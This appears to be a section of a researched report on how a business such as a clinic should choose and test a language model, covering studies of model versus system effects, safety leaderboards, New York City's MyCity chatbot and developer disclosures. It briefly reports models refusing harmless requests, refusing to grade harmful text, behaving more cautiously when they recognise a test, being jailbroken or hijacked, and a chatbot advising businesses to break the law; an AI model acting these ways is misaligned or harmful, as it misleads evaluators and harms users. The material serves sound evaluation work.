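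## How much of a failure is due to the model and how much to the system around it?

A business that picks a mediocre model can still improve its product by writing careful instructions, supplying good documents, filtering the replies and having staff check them. Anthropic's extra safeguards, for example, cut successful attacks on one browser agent to almost none without changing the model. If a business can improve its product that much after choosing a model, the choice may matter much less than it seems.

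The best evidence for this objection comes from radiology. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 open-weight models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the same 200 multiple-choice questions under six conditions. The questions described scans in words instead of showing them.

In the simplest condition, the model got only the question. In another, it also got a short note in which a radiologist explained why the correct option was right without naming it. A third condition added one distracting sentence to that note. The other three used material from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference. One gave the model a set of retrieved passages, another gave it as much retrieved text as it could take in, and the last gave it a report from an agentic system that had broken the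 question into parts, searched for each and summarised the results.

Before the test, the radiologist marked every answer option that could plausibly lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement. A model made a high-risk error if it chose a wrong option with that mark. The researchers also asked each question repeatedly, usually 20 times, and counted a high-risk error as dangerous overconfidence if the model gave that answer very consistently.

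| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Radiologist's note | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Note plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Retrieved passages | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Agentic report | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as possible | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

The radiologist's notes made all 34 models more accurate and cut high-risk errors by more than three-quarters. Giving the models as much text as possible barely improved their accuracy compared with giving them only the question, and it made them 50% slower.

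The 34 models were slightly more accurate with the agentic report than with the retrieved passages, but they were also dangerously overconfident more often. One likely reason is that every model got the same report, so a misleading report could lead them all to the same wrong answer. On one chest question, 17.6% of the models made a high-risk error with the retrieved passages, but all 34 made one with the agentic report, so choosing a different model from that group would not have prevented the failure.

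### What a share of the variation means

Wind and colleagues also used variance decomposition to calculate how much of the variation in the results came from the condition and how much from the model's family, such as Llama or Qwen. For example, suppose the clinic tests two models with and without a set of approved leaflets.

| | Without leaflets | With leaflets |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 90% |
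| Model B | 80% | 100% |

The four results average 85%. They differ from that average by 15, 5, 5 and 15 points, and the squares of these differences add up to 500, which is the total variation.

The average is 75% without leaflets and 95% with them, each 10 points from the overall average of 85%. If only leaflets mattered, all four results would lie 10 points from the overall average, and the squares of those distances would add up to 400. Leaflets therefore account for 400/500, or 80%, of the variation. The two models average 80% and 90%, each 5 points from 85%, so the model accounts for the other 100/500, or 20%.

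Suppose instead that the leaflets are worse and add only 5 points to each model's accuracy. By the same calculation, the leaflets account for 20% of the variation and the choice of model for 80%. Model B is still 10 points better than Model A, so the model's share has quadrupled only because the leaflets are less useful.

In the radiology study, the shares were as follows.

| Source of variation | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
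|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | 43% | 45% | 38% |
| Model family | 9% | 8% | 17% |
| Families responding differently to conditions | 6% | 4% | 8% |
| Unexplained | 42% | 43% | 37% |

The set-up explains almost five times as much of the variation as the model family does, but this comparison understates the model's effect because it leaves out differences within a family. The Llama family in this study, for example, includes models with 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, and the differences between them are counted as unexplained variation. Only the model differs between results from the same condition, so the 57% of the variation in accuracy that the condition doesn't explain comes from differences between models, including some chance. The figure is 55% for high-risk errors and 62% for dangerous overconfidence.

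The condition's share also depends heavily on notes written by a radiologist who knew the correct answers. A clinic can't get notes like these for a question that a patient has just typed. Wind and colleagues therefore treat them as an upper limit on what good evidence could achieve, not as something a hospital could deploy.

If we leave out the two conditions that used the notes, average accuracy ranges only from 73.5% to 78.1%. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the condition then accounts for only about 2% to 3% of the variation in accuracy and 3% to 5% of the variation in high-risk errors. This assumes that the models differed from each other no more with the notes than without them, which fits the results Wind and colleagues report. Among the set-ups a business could use, the model mattered far more than the condition.

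The objection is stronger for a product that gets the same questions repeatedly. A clinic could have a doctor write approved notes on fevers, common medicines and when to call an ambulance. Those notes might come close to the radiologist's if the software reliably matched each question to the right note.

### How much the size of the model mattered

The study also gives results for some individual models. Each cell in this table shows accuracy, followed by the rate of high-risk errors.

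| Model | Question only | Retrieved passages | Note plus a distracting sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 70.1%, 14.0% | 70.1%, 12.5% | 93.4%, 3.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 68.9%, 13.5% | 74.3%, 9.0% | 92.9%, 3.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 78.9%, 9.0% | 81.5%, 8.0% | 94.4%, 2.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.9%, 8.0% | 84.0%, 5.5% | 93.9%, 1.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 (675B) | 82.9%, 7.5% | 87.4%, 5.0% | 94.9%, 3.5% |

When given the question alone or with retrieved passages, the larger Qwen models were more accurate and made fewer high-risk errors. With the notes, all five models were about equally accurate. Qwen3 4B with a note was more accurate than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 without one (92.9% against 88.4%). A business with excellent documents could therefore save a lot of money by using a small model.

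With ordinary retrieval, the choice of model made a large difference. Adding retrieved passages raised the average model's accuracy by 2.5 points, while switching from Llama 3 8B to Mistral Large 3 would have raised accuracy by 17.3 points and cut high-risk errors from 12.5% to 5.0%. Llama 3 8B is an old model that few buyers would now consider, but the gap between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models in the table was still nearly 10 points.

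Size may not cause all these differences, because the models also differ in design and training. Wind and colleagues did not try to separate these effects, and they tested no closed models. The error rates are also uncertain, because one radiologist marked 33.4% of the answer options as high-risk while a second marked 69.0%, and the two agreed on only 59.8% of the options.

Wind and colleagues conclude that a clinical team should concentrate on its evidence, because it has more control over that than over the choice of model. This may be true of a hospital that can only use models small enough for its own computers. But a clinic that rents its model can probably switch to a better one with less work than writing and maintaining hundreds of notes.

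### A study in which the model mattered more

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a larger experiment that covered closed models. Gringras ran six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on four safety tests. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work into several steps. Across 60,112 answers, the choice of model explained 1.5% of the variation, the choice of scaffold 0.5%, and the choice of test 15.1%.

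These shares are small partly because Gringras analysed individual answers, each scored as safe or unsafe, so most of the variation was between questions. Wind and colleagues analysed averages over 200 questions, which smooths out that variation. We can therefore compare the model with the scaffold within Gringras's experiment, but not the 1.5% with Wind and colleagues' 9%.

The five models with results on all four tests gave safe answers between 67.0% (Llama 4) and 85.2% (Opus 4.6) of the time when they answered directly. Two of the three scaffolds lowered the overall average by less than one point. The third, which split each question into parts, lowered it by 7.3 points. Some of this drop came from the testing method, because the scaffold usually lost the multiple-choice options when it split the question. Restoring the options on two of the tests recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss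 for four of five models, but none for Llama 4.

None of these scaffolds added documents or output filters, the changes most likely to help a clinic. Gringras also used Opus 4.6 to build most of the testing software, so someone else should confirm that model's high score. The experiment is still a useful counterweight to the radiology study because its scaffolds are simplified versions of common designs, and none depends on notes written by someone who knew the answers.

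The same change to a system can also help one model and harm another. On a test of whether models simply agree with the user's opinion, the third scaffold lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. In another experiment, Gringras added a step that pressed the models to check for bias. Opus 4.6's accuracy on questions about bias fell from 96.3% to 94.0%, but Mistral Large 2's fell from 88.7% to 66.7%. A business that added this check to make its product fairer could unknowingly make it much less accurate on such questions, depending on the model.

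### When either change would have prevented the failure

Suppose a parent asks the clinic's chatbot how much of a medicine to give a baby, and the search software supplies a leaflet written for adults. The clinic's model copies the adult dose. A better model would have noticed that the leaflet was for adults and told the parent to call a doctor.

| | Adult leaflet | Baby leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic's model | Dangerous dose | Safe answer |
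| Better model | Safe answer | Safe answer |

This failure happened only because of both the model and the leaflet, so the clinic could have prevented it by changing either one. Responsibility therefore can't be meaningfully split into, say, 60% for the model and 40% for the leaflet. Variance decomposition can't provide such a split either, because it describes how results differ across many cases, not what caused one of them.

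Neumann and Singh argue that safety testing often misses failures of this kind. They describe two kinds of cascade. In a component cascade, each part of a system changes what the next part receives, as the search software did with the leaflet. In a stakeholder cascade, different organisations control the parts, and none can see the whole system.

An audit of the model alone would not cover the clinic's leaflets, while one of the finished chatbot might catch the dangerous dose but might not show where it came from. Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison to explain the difficulty. You can pick a bad ingredient out of a salad, but in a blended soup you may not know which ingredient tastes wrong, or whether the problem is the combination.

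Neumann and Singh want auditors to trace data through the whole system as well as test models. Tracing is harder with agents, which may choose different tools each time they run. The two offer no measurements, so we can't tell from their paper how often failures come from a combination of parts. Auditing whole systems would be expensive, because each product needs its own audit, whereas thousands of businesses can use the results of one good model test. A sensible business would use the model tests to draw up a shortlist and then test its own system with each shortlisted model.

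### Swapping only the model

A business can test whether its choice of model contributed to a particular failure by rerunning the same system with only the model swapped. It needs a record of everything the original model received, including the instructions, the conversation, any retrieved documents and the results from other software. It should rerun the original model too, because the same model often answers the same question differently from one run to the next.

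Suppose the clinic's model gives the dangerous dose in 18 of 20 reruns, and another model gives it in 1 of 20. Then the choice of model clearly contributed, even though the leaflet was also wrong. If both models give it 18 times, the clinic should go back to its original model and swap the leaflet instead.

A failure can be partly due to the model even if swapping in another model doesn't fix it, because models share weaknesses. Without notes, all 34 models in the radiology study got one question wrong, and 33 of them chose a high-risk answer. Swapping one of those 33 for another would still have produced a high-risk answer, but a model with better medical knowledge might have got the question right.

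Rare failures take many reruns to detect. If a model makes a mistake in 10% of runs, there is about a 12% chance that it won't appear in 20 reruns (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). A replacement model that makes no mistakes in 30 reruns could still have a true failure rate of nearly 10%.

It can also be hard to change only the model. A rented model usually comes with its developer's filters, so swapping the model may change the filters too. That is fine if the clinic only needs to know which service to buy, but the test won't show whether the original model's training caused the failure. The new model may also do worse because the clinic refined its instructions for the old one.

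Long conversations are harder still, because the patient's later messages were responses to the original model's replies. A different first reply might have led the patient to write something else. With an agent, the business needs a safe copy of its systems, since the new model may take different actions.

The choice of replacement model also matters. If the failure disappears only with a model that costs 100 times as much, the failure was avoidable, but the clinic's original choice may not have been careless. A fairer comparison would use models the clinic could have afforded when it chose.

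Outsiders can rarely run this test because they don't have the records. The Kumma bear was an exception, since owners could switch the toy's model themselves and ask the same questions again. Incident counts, such as the one by Gao and colleagues, can't replace this test.

### New York City's chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners understand the city's rules. When reporters from The Markup and THE CITY, two non-profit newsrooms, tested it in 2024, it suggested that businesses could take a cut of their workers' tips and that landlords could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage and said shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids.

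Mayor Eric Adams admitted that the answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept the chatbot online, according to Associated Press' *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). The city later added warnings, improved some answers and seemed to limit which questions the chatbot would answer. Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable", and the city had taken it down by February 4, 2026, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Building its foundations alone had reportedly cost nearly $600,000.

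This coverage doesn't show whether the city chose the wrong model. The Markup reports that the city built the chatbot on Microsoft's cloud platform, but doesn't name the model or its version, or describe a rerun with a different model. The chatbot could have failed to give the correct minimum wage for several reasons. If it searched city documents before answering, the search might have missed the right page, or the model might not have used it. If it relied on what the model had learned in training, that information might have been wrong or out of date.

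The city could have narrowed this down by checking what text the model received before each wrong answer. If the model received the law on cash payments and still told shops they could refuse cash, a better model would probably have helped. If the law was missing, the main fault was in the search or the documents, although a more cautious model might have declined to answer.

The city's repairs don't show whether the model or the system around it was at fault, because outsiders don't know whether the city changed the model, the documents or the instructions. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concludes that the city poorly managed the wider MyCity project, on which it spent $100 million. But poor management can lead to either a badly chosen model or badly prepared documents. If the city had published the model's name and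 the text it received before each wrong answer, anyone could have tested other models on the same text.

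## Which tests would show that a model fits a use?

Public rankings of model safety are free and can help a clinic rule out weak candidates. But they show how models answered other people's questions, so the clinic has to test a model on the kinds of messages its own patients write to find out how the model will respond to them.

### What the public rankings score

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs AILuminate, a safety test for general chatbots. The official test has 12,000 private prompts per language and covers 12 kinds of harm, including violent crime, self-harm and unqualified medical advice. AI graders decide which replies break the rules. Most grades compare the model with a reference based on two small open-weight models. "Good" means between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many bad replies as the reference. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed limit, which is fewer than 0.1% bad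 replies. A buyer therefore can't tell from a "Good" grade how often a model fails.

Stanford University's *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) ranks models by their average score on five test sets, which cover social bias, harmful requests, attempts to get around refusals, and needless refusals. By June 2026 the ranking included 81 models. According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have kept the site running since June 1 and will add no new results, so buyers won't find the latest models there.

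Businesses that rent models through Microsoft's cloud can see a safety ranking in its catalogue, Foundry. Microsoft bases this ranking on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests that HELM Safety also uses. Microsoft sends the requests without jailbreaks and switches its own filters off. The original HarmBench evaluation wrapped each request in 16 kinds of attack, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, so two HarmBench scores can come from tests of very different difficulty.

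Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index, launched on December 1, that also penalises over-refusal. It combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on the first. Gray Swan, which ran the hijacking competition, publishes separate scores for each danger in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of working on GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance on Gemini 4 Neon.

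| Ranking | What it scores | How it tests | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Harmful replies of 12 kinds | One message, one reply | Separate jailbreak test published as a draft |
| HELM Safety | Average of five test sets | Mostly direct requests | No new results since June 1 |
| Microsoft Foundry | Harmful replies on HarmBench | Direct requests, filters off | Preview version |
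| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | Direct requests and common attacks | Just launched |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Misuse, hijacking, cheating by agents, excessive agreement and more | 17 private benchmarks | 78 model reports |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies instead of models. Seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. Anthropic got the highest grade. The grade might help the clinic judge a supplier, but not choose between Anthropic's Haiku and Opus.

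### Why a good score may not carry over

Most of these rankings test whether a model refuses requests that nobody should help with. The clinic's worst failures could come from requests that the chatbot should answer, such as a question about a feverish baby. AILuminate covers medical advice but mainly checks whether the advice includes a disclaimer, so a dangerous dose followed by "please consult a doctor" might pass. Artificial Analysis deliberately starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out areas such as privacy, where the right answer depends heavily on context.

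An average can also combine results that the clinic needs to see separately. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined the four HELM Safety test sets that measure responses to harmful requests. On three of them, models passed 92% to 94% of the questions on average, which leaves little room to distinguish good models. Only HarmBench, with a 67% pass rate, still separated them well. But a quarter of its questions ask a model to reproduce copyrighted text, which is unlikely to be a clinic's main concern.

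Stewart and colleagues then checked whether HarmBench measures a single tendency to refuse. They hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them. Their predictions were better when they gave each model three separate ability scores, for direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario, and copyright, than when they gave it only one. The error was 0.258 with three scores and 0.322 for the best version with one. A model can therefore rank higher overall and still be worse at refusing the requests a particular buyer cares about. Microsoft publishes separate rankings for the same three groups, and a buyer should use those.

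A model that is strict about refusing requests isn't necessarily truthful. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found three underlying abilities, which it called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.01). Models that did well on HarmBench and a similar test of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly at answering harmless ones (correlations of −0.67 to −0.77). A clinic that picked the model that refused the most harmful requests would therefore probably get one that also turned away more parents with harmless questions.

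The "contextual harm" group is less convincing. Its two benchmarks are the only ones of the eight that the researchers graded by looking for set phrases, so some of what they have in common may come from the grading method.

Safety rankings can change when someone tries to get past a model's refusals. In Kaiyom and colleagues' tests, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.913 on plain HarmBench requests and GPT-4o mini scored 0.849. When the requests included text meant to break refusals, the order reversed, with Haiku falling to 0.625 and GPT-4o mini to 0.765. Those models are old, but the problem persists. MLCommons tested 39 models, and all did worse under attack than on its ordinary safety test. Conley and Chang (2026) found in *Proprietary Problems* that closed models also ranked differently in single-message tests than in longer conversations.

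Models may have seen a test's questions before. HarmBench is public, so developers can train on it, deliberately or by accident. MLCommons and Gray Swan keep their test questions private for this reason. A model might also behave more cautiously when it recognises a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for this by checking whether a model failed easy questions while passing hard ones. They caught at least 80% of the models they had instructed to be extra cautious on only some questions, using a threshold that would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models.

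The buyer's settings also affect the results. In MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, two Mistral models rose from "Fair" to "Good" when they ran with a filter on their replies. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models without filters. As with CAISI's comparisons, a business that adds its own filters could get a different result.

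The clinic could still use the rankings to rule out a model that scores very poorly, especially if it does badly on several of them. A small lead at the top isn't a good reason to choose one model over another.

### The trouble with adding up the scores

A buyer also has to weigh safety against price and quality. Joonbakhsh, Adalı and colleagues (2026), in *HugSelect*, describe a tool that ranks 71,274 models on Hugging Face. The user describes a project in ordinary language, and an AI model turns the description into criteria with weights that add up to 1. Each candidate gets a score between 0 and 1 on each criterion. HugSelect multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results:

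*R* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*s*ₖ

It also shows how much each criterion contributed, so the buyer can question the ranking. This is an advantage over asking a chatbot for a recommendation.

The running example is a clinical question-answering assistant. Task and licence each have a weight of 0.25, file format has 0.20, and perceived efficiency and reliability have 0.15 each, while safety has no weight. The example also specifies a quantised copy, although compression can change what a model refuses.

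HugSelect could score almost no models on safety, even if a user asked it to. Its quality scores come from comments on Hugging Face, Reddit and Stack Overflow, not from tests. An AI model sorts the comments by topic, and a candidate's score on a topic is the share of its comments on that topic that are positive. Only 10 of the 30,214 comments were about safety. HugSelect needs at least three comments to score a model on a topic, so at most three of the 71,274 models could have a safety score. Simpler lists have the same gap. In *Comparison of Large Language Models for Deployment Requirements*, Yaman, Schwab and colleagues (2025) list 108 open models by licence and hardware needs, but they tested none of them.

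To evaluate HugSelect, Joonbakhsh and colleagues took 44 cases from published research and checked whether its top ten included the model that the original researchers had used. It did in 61% of cases, compared with 64% for Claude, 52% for ChatGPT and 39% for Gemini, all in older versions. When any model from the same family counted as a match, HugSelect's rate rose to 91%. Without the community comments, its exact-match rate fell to 41%. A match doesn't show that the model worked well, because HugSelect and the researchers might both have picked it for its popularity. Ten people who tried the tool for ten minutes found it useful and easy to use, but the trial didn't test whether they chose better models.

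A weighted sum has a more basic flaw that better data wouldn't fix. Suppose the clinic compares two models and gives the cheaper one a higher cost score.

| | Cost (weight 0.4) | Accuracy (weight 0.4) | Safety (weight 0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.74 |
| Model B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 |

Model A scores highest because its low cost makes up for its poor safety. A model with perfect scores for cost and accuracy and 0 for safety would score even higher, at 0.80.

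HugSelect tests how a ranking changes when the weights move by 20%, but this might not reveal the problem. If the clinic raised the safety weight from 0.20 to 0.24 and reduced the other two equally, Model A would still rank first, by 0.718 to 0.710. Model B ranks first only when the safety weight exceeds 0.25. Even then, a new model that is cheaper but unsafe could outrank it.

The clinic can avoid this by setting a minimum safety score. If the minimum is 0.7, Model A is excluded before the ranking starts, however cheap it is. HugSelect can treat some requirements as essential in this way. *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025) describes a Foundry chart for finding the best-performing model above a chosen safety level. The minimum is only as reliable as the test used to score the models, which for Foundry's chart is HarmBench.

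### Choosing a model for the clinic

The clinic could choose a model for its patient chatbot as follows.

1. List who will write to the chatbot and how a reply could hurt them. The list should include tired parents, people in crisis, people who speak little English, and people trying to break the chatbot. Receptionists will know a lot of this already.
2. Set the minimum requirements before looking at any replies. For each dangerous question, a doctor should write down what a safe answer must include, because it is easy to make excuses for a fluent answer afterwards. The clinic also needs a limit on wrongful refusals.
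3. Draw up a shortlist of three or four models, using prices, data rules and the public rankings.
4. Build test conversations from real requests, such as old emails and notes of phone calls, after removing anything that identifies a patient. Keep the spelling mistakes and the missing details, such as a baby's age. Add follow-up messages, and write extra cases for dangers too rare to appear in the records.
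5. Run every candidate in the complete system, with the leaflets, instructions, filters and host that the clinic plans to use. Adjust the instructions for each candidate on some of the cases and keep the rest for the final comparison. Run each case several times.
6. Count harmful answers and wrongful refusals separately. Drop any candidate that misses a minimum, then rank the others on price and quality.
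7. Pilot the winner with staff checking each reply before a patient sees it.
8. After launch, read a random sample of conversations every week as well as the complaints. A patient who gets a wrong answer may not know to complain.
9. Repeat the tests whenever the model, instructions, leaflets, filters or host changes.

For the fourth step, the clinic could copy FORTRESS, a test that, according to Scale Labs, pairs every harmful request with a similar harmless one. The clinic could pair a question from someone planning an overdose with one from a parent whose toddler has swallowed some tablets.

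Suppose the clinic allows no harmful answers in 300 dangerous conversations and no more than 15 refusals in 300 harmless ones. A model with no harmful answers and 45 refusals fails, and so does a model with nine harmful answers and no refusals, even though the second makes far fewer mistakes in total.

Full retesting after every small change would be expensive. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe a way to shorten public benchmarks. They estimate each question's difficulty, *b*, and how sharply it separates models, *a*. A model with ability *θ* then passes the question with probability

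*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

The question provides *a*²*P*(1 − *P*) units of information about the model, where *P* is the model's chance of passing and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. This is highest when the model has an even chance of passing. The researchers always asked the most informative question next, and could estimate the full score on several benchmarks from about ten questions, at 97% to 99% less cost.

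A short test like this could warn the clinic that its host has switched models, but it couldn't show that dangerous answers are rare. The clinic wants a model that almost always passes the question about the feverish baby, and finding an occasional failure takes many trials.

### How many clean trials are enough?

If a model fails at rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%. For small *p*, that happens when *np* is about 3, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

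A clinic that sees no failures in 300 trials can rule out failure rates much above 1%, but not a rate of 1%, which might be tolerable for questions about parking. If one trial fails, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

Suppose a software supplier runs the same chatbot for many clinics and handles 100,000 conversations a day. Even after a perfect test score, the failure rate could be as high as 1%, which would mean 1,000 failures a day. The supplier would need 30,000 trials without a failure to lower that limit to ten failures a day, and 300,000 to lower it to one.

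The supplier can learn more from its trials by concentrating on the dangerous questions. If 1% of conversations are about feverish babies, a random sample of 300 will include only about three of them. But 300 trials of questions about feverish babies, with no failures, would put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate for that subject, or 10 of the 1,000 such conversations a day.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question don't count as 300 independent trials, because a model that handles one version will probably handle most of the others. Testing with 300 polite, well-spelled messages also doesn't show much about how the model will handle the rude or misspelled ones that real users send.

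Ten bad answers a day about feverish babies would still be far too many, and few businesses could run enough trials to rule out much rarer failures. For the worst dangers, a protection that doesn't depend on the model's judgement makes more sense, such as software that shows the emergency number whenever a message mentions both a baby and a fever.

### Can another model grade the answers?

Most public benchmarks use AI models to grade these answers. Kaiyom and colleagues found that some models refused to grade harmful text. On one set of especially bad replies, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a usable grade only 72.8% of the time, while GPT-4o graded every reply. A business that ignores the missing grades may be leaving the worst answers out of its results. Stewart and colleagues report that HELM Safety was still using GPT-4o and another 2024 model as its graders in June 2026.

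Newer graders should be better, but they still make mistakes. MLCommons warns that the error rates of the graders in its draft jailbreak test are "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions".

High agreement with experts can be misleading when failures are rare. If 2% of a chatbot's answers are harmful, a grader that calls every answer safe will agree with a doctor 98% of the time. The clinic needs to know what share of harmful answers the grader catches. To measure this, it could have a doctor collect or write 100 harmful answers, mix them with safe ones, and count how many of the 100 the grader flags.

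Suppose the grader catches 80 of the 100. If it then flags nothing in 300 trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/(0.8 × 300), or 1.25%, instead of 1%. The increase is fairly small, so an imperfect grader can still be very useful. The calculation assumes that the grader catches the chatbot's real failures at the same rate. It may not if both models share a blind spot, such as not knowing that fever is an emergency in a very young baby.

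### What it costs, and whether it works

Running the tests is cheap. Suppose a test conversation uses 3,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. At OpenAI's November prices, 1,000 conversations would cost about $80 with GPT-6 Astra and 80 cents with GPT-6 Luna.

Reading them costs much more. If a doctor spends three minutes on each conversation, reading 1,000 for each of three candidates takes 150 hours, or $15,000 at $100 an hour. If an AI grader screens everything first and the doctor reads only the 10% it flags and a random tenth of the rest, the doctor's time falls to about 29 hours and the cost to about $2,900. These figures exclude writing the cases, which would take considerable work the first time. A small clinic might reasonably ask its software supplier to do the testing and share the results, since the supplier can spread the cost over many customers.

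There is little direct evidence that tailored tests predict failures in use. It would help to follow teams through real projects and check whether the models they chose met their needs over time, but Joonbakhsh and colleagues leave such a study to future work.

There is better evidence that testers can find serious failures by asking realistic questions, as they did with the Kumma bear and New York City's chatbot. But those testers were looking for failures, so their results don't show how often ordinary users encountered them.

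The clinic can check its own tests during the pilot. Before the pilot starts, it should write down how many failures it expects. If the tests suggested the chatbot would wrongly refuse 1% of harmless questions, but it refuses 4% of those patients send, the test cases probably don't resemble what patients write. The clinic should then add the pilot conversations to its test set and compare the candidates again before letting the chatbot's answers reach patients unchecked.

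## What information and guidance do integrators get from developers and public bodies?

Developers have already run some of the tests a clinic would want to see before choosing a model, and they publish many of the results in model cards and system cards. These documents describe what a model is for, how it did in tests and where it goes wrong. The table lists six things the clinic would want to know. The last column shows whether each appears in the standard form that the EU's voluntary code of practice provides for informing integrators.

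| What the clinic wants to know | Example from a developer | In the EU form for integrators? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended and excluded uses | OpenAI does not intend gpt-oss for diagnosis or treatment | Yes |
| Safety results for each tier and set-up | Anthropic gives refusal and hijacking rates for several Claude tiers | No |
| Known weaknesses | OpenAI warns that Whisper may add words nobody spoke | No |
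| Suitable languages and ages | OpenAI says nobody under 13 may use its models | Only if the usage policy covers them |
| Safeguards included | OpenAI warns that businesses running gpt-oss may have to add their own | No |
| Changes in behaviour between versions | Google says it trained Gemini 2.5 to refuse less than 2.0 | No |

Each item is available for at least one model, but the clinic would have to search for it. Google described the change in refusals in a technical report on a whole generation of models. OpenAI stated its age limit in a reply to the consumer group that tested the Kumma bear. The clinic would also have to check that the results apply to the service it plans to buy, since Anthropic's hijacking figures exclude the extra protections in Anthropic's own products.

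The pages that help customers choose a model are much easier to find than system cards, but they focus on things other than safety. A buyer who relied on Anthropic's explanation of its range would learn that Haiku is cheaper than Opus, but not that attackers hijacked Haiku far more often in one of Anthropic's tests. A line about this next to the price would probably reach more small businesses than another chapter in a system card.

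### What the Transparency Index measures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 developers scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about their flagship models. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. The researchers compiled the other six from public information, using AI agents to help find it and checking each item themselves.

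| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The overall average was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Some of that drop may be because the researchers changed many of the questions and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But some developers did become more secretive. For example, in 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much energy it used for training, but it didn't in 2025.

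Companies earn points for disclosing information, not for having safe models, so a company could score well by publishing alarming test results. Many of the points are also for information that the clinic has little use for. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover the resources that go into building a model, such as training data and computing power. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses earned around five times as many points on these indicators as the others did, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Much of their overall lead therefore comes from disclosing information about training.

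A total score can also hide the item a buyer cares about most. Anthropic disclosed all but two of the items that OpenAI did, as well as some that OpenAI didn't, but one of the two missing items was its policy on keeping and deleting data. A clinic worried about patients' messages might care more about that policy than about the rest of the index.

Wan and colleagues found that developers usually report a wide range of tests but often leave out details that outsiders would need to repeat them. None adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the test questions. A clinic therefore can't easily tell whether a model scored well because it is capable or because its training data included the answers.

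Open-weight developers scored higher on average than closed ones, but their scores varied widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are much more influential, averaged 30. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that a company can release a model's parameters without disclosing much about how it assessed the risks.

The clinic also can't use the index to choose between a company's model tiers, because the index covers only one model per company. The models it covers are now old: Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5.

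### What EU law makes developers tell integrators

*Article 53* of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep documentation up to date and make it available to companies that "intend to integrate" the model into an AI system, so an integrator can ask for it while still comparing models. If the clinic buys a finished chatbot, the software supplier would probably have to make the request.

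The documentation must give integrators "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and help them meet their own legal duties. The minimum contents listed in the European Commission's *Annex XII* are mostly technical. They include the model's intended tasks, usage policy, release date, size, input and output formats, licence and training data, but not safety results.

Developers can record this information on the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which the code of practice provides. Ticks beside each row show whether the information is for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or integrators. Developers should give integrators the information marked for them without being asked, but the AI Office and national authorities have to request theirs.

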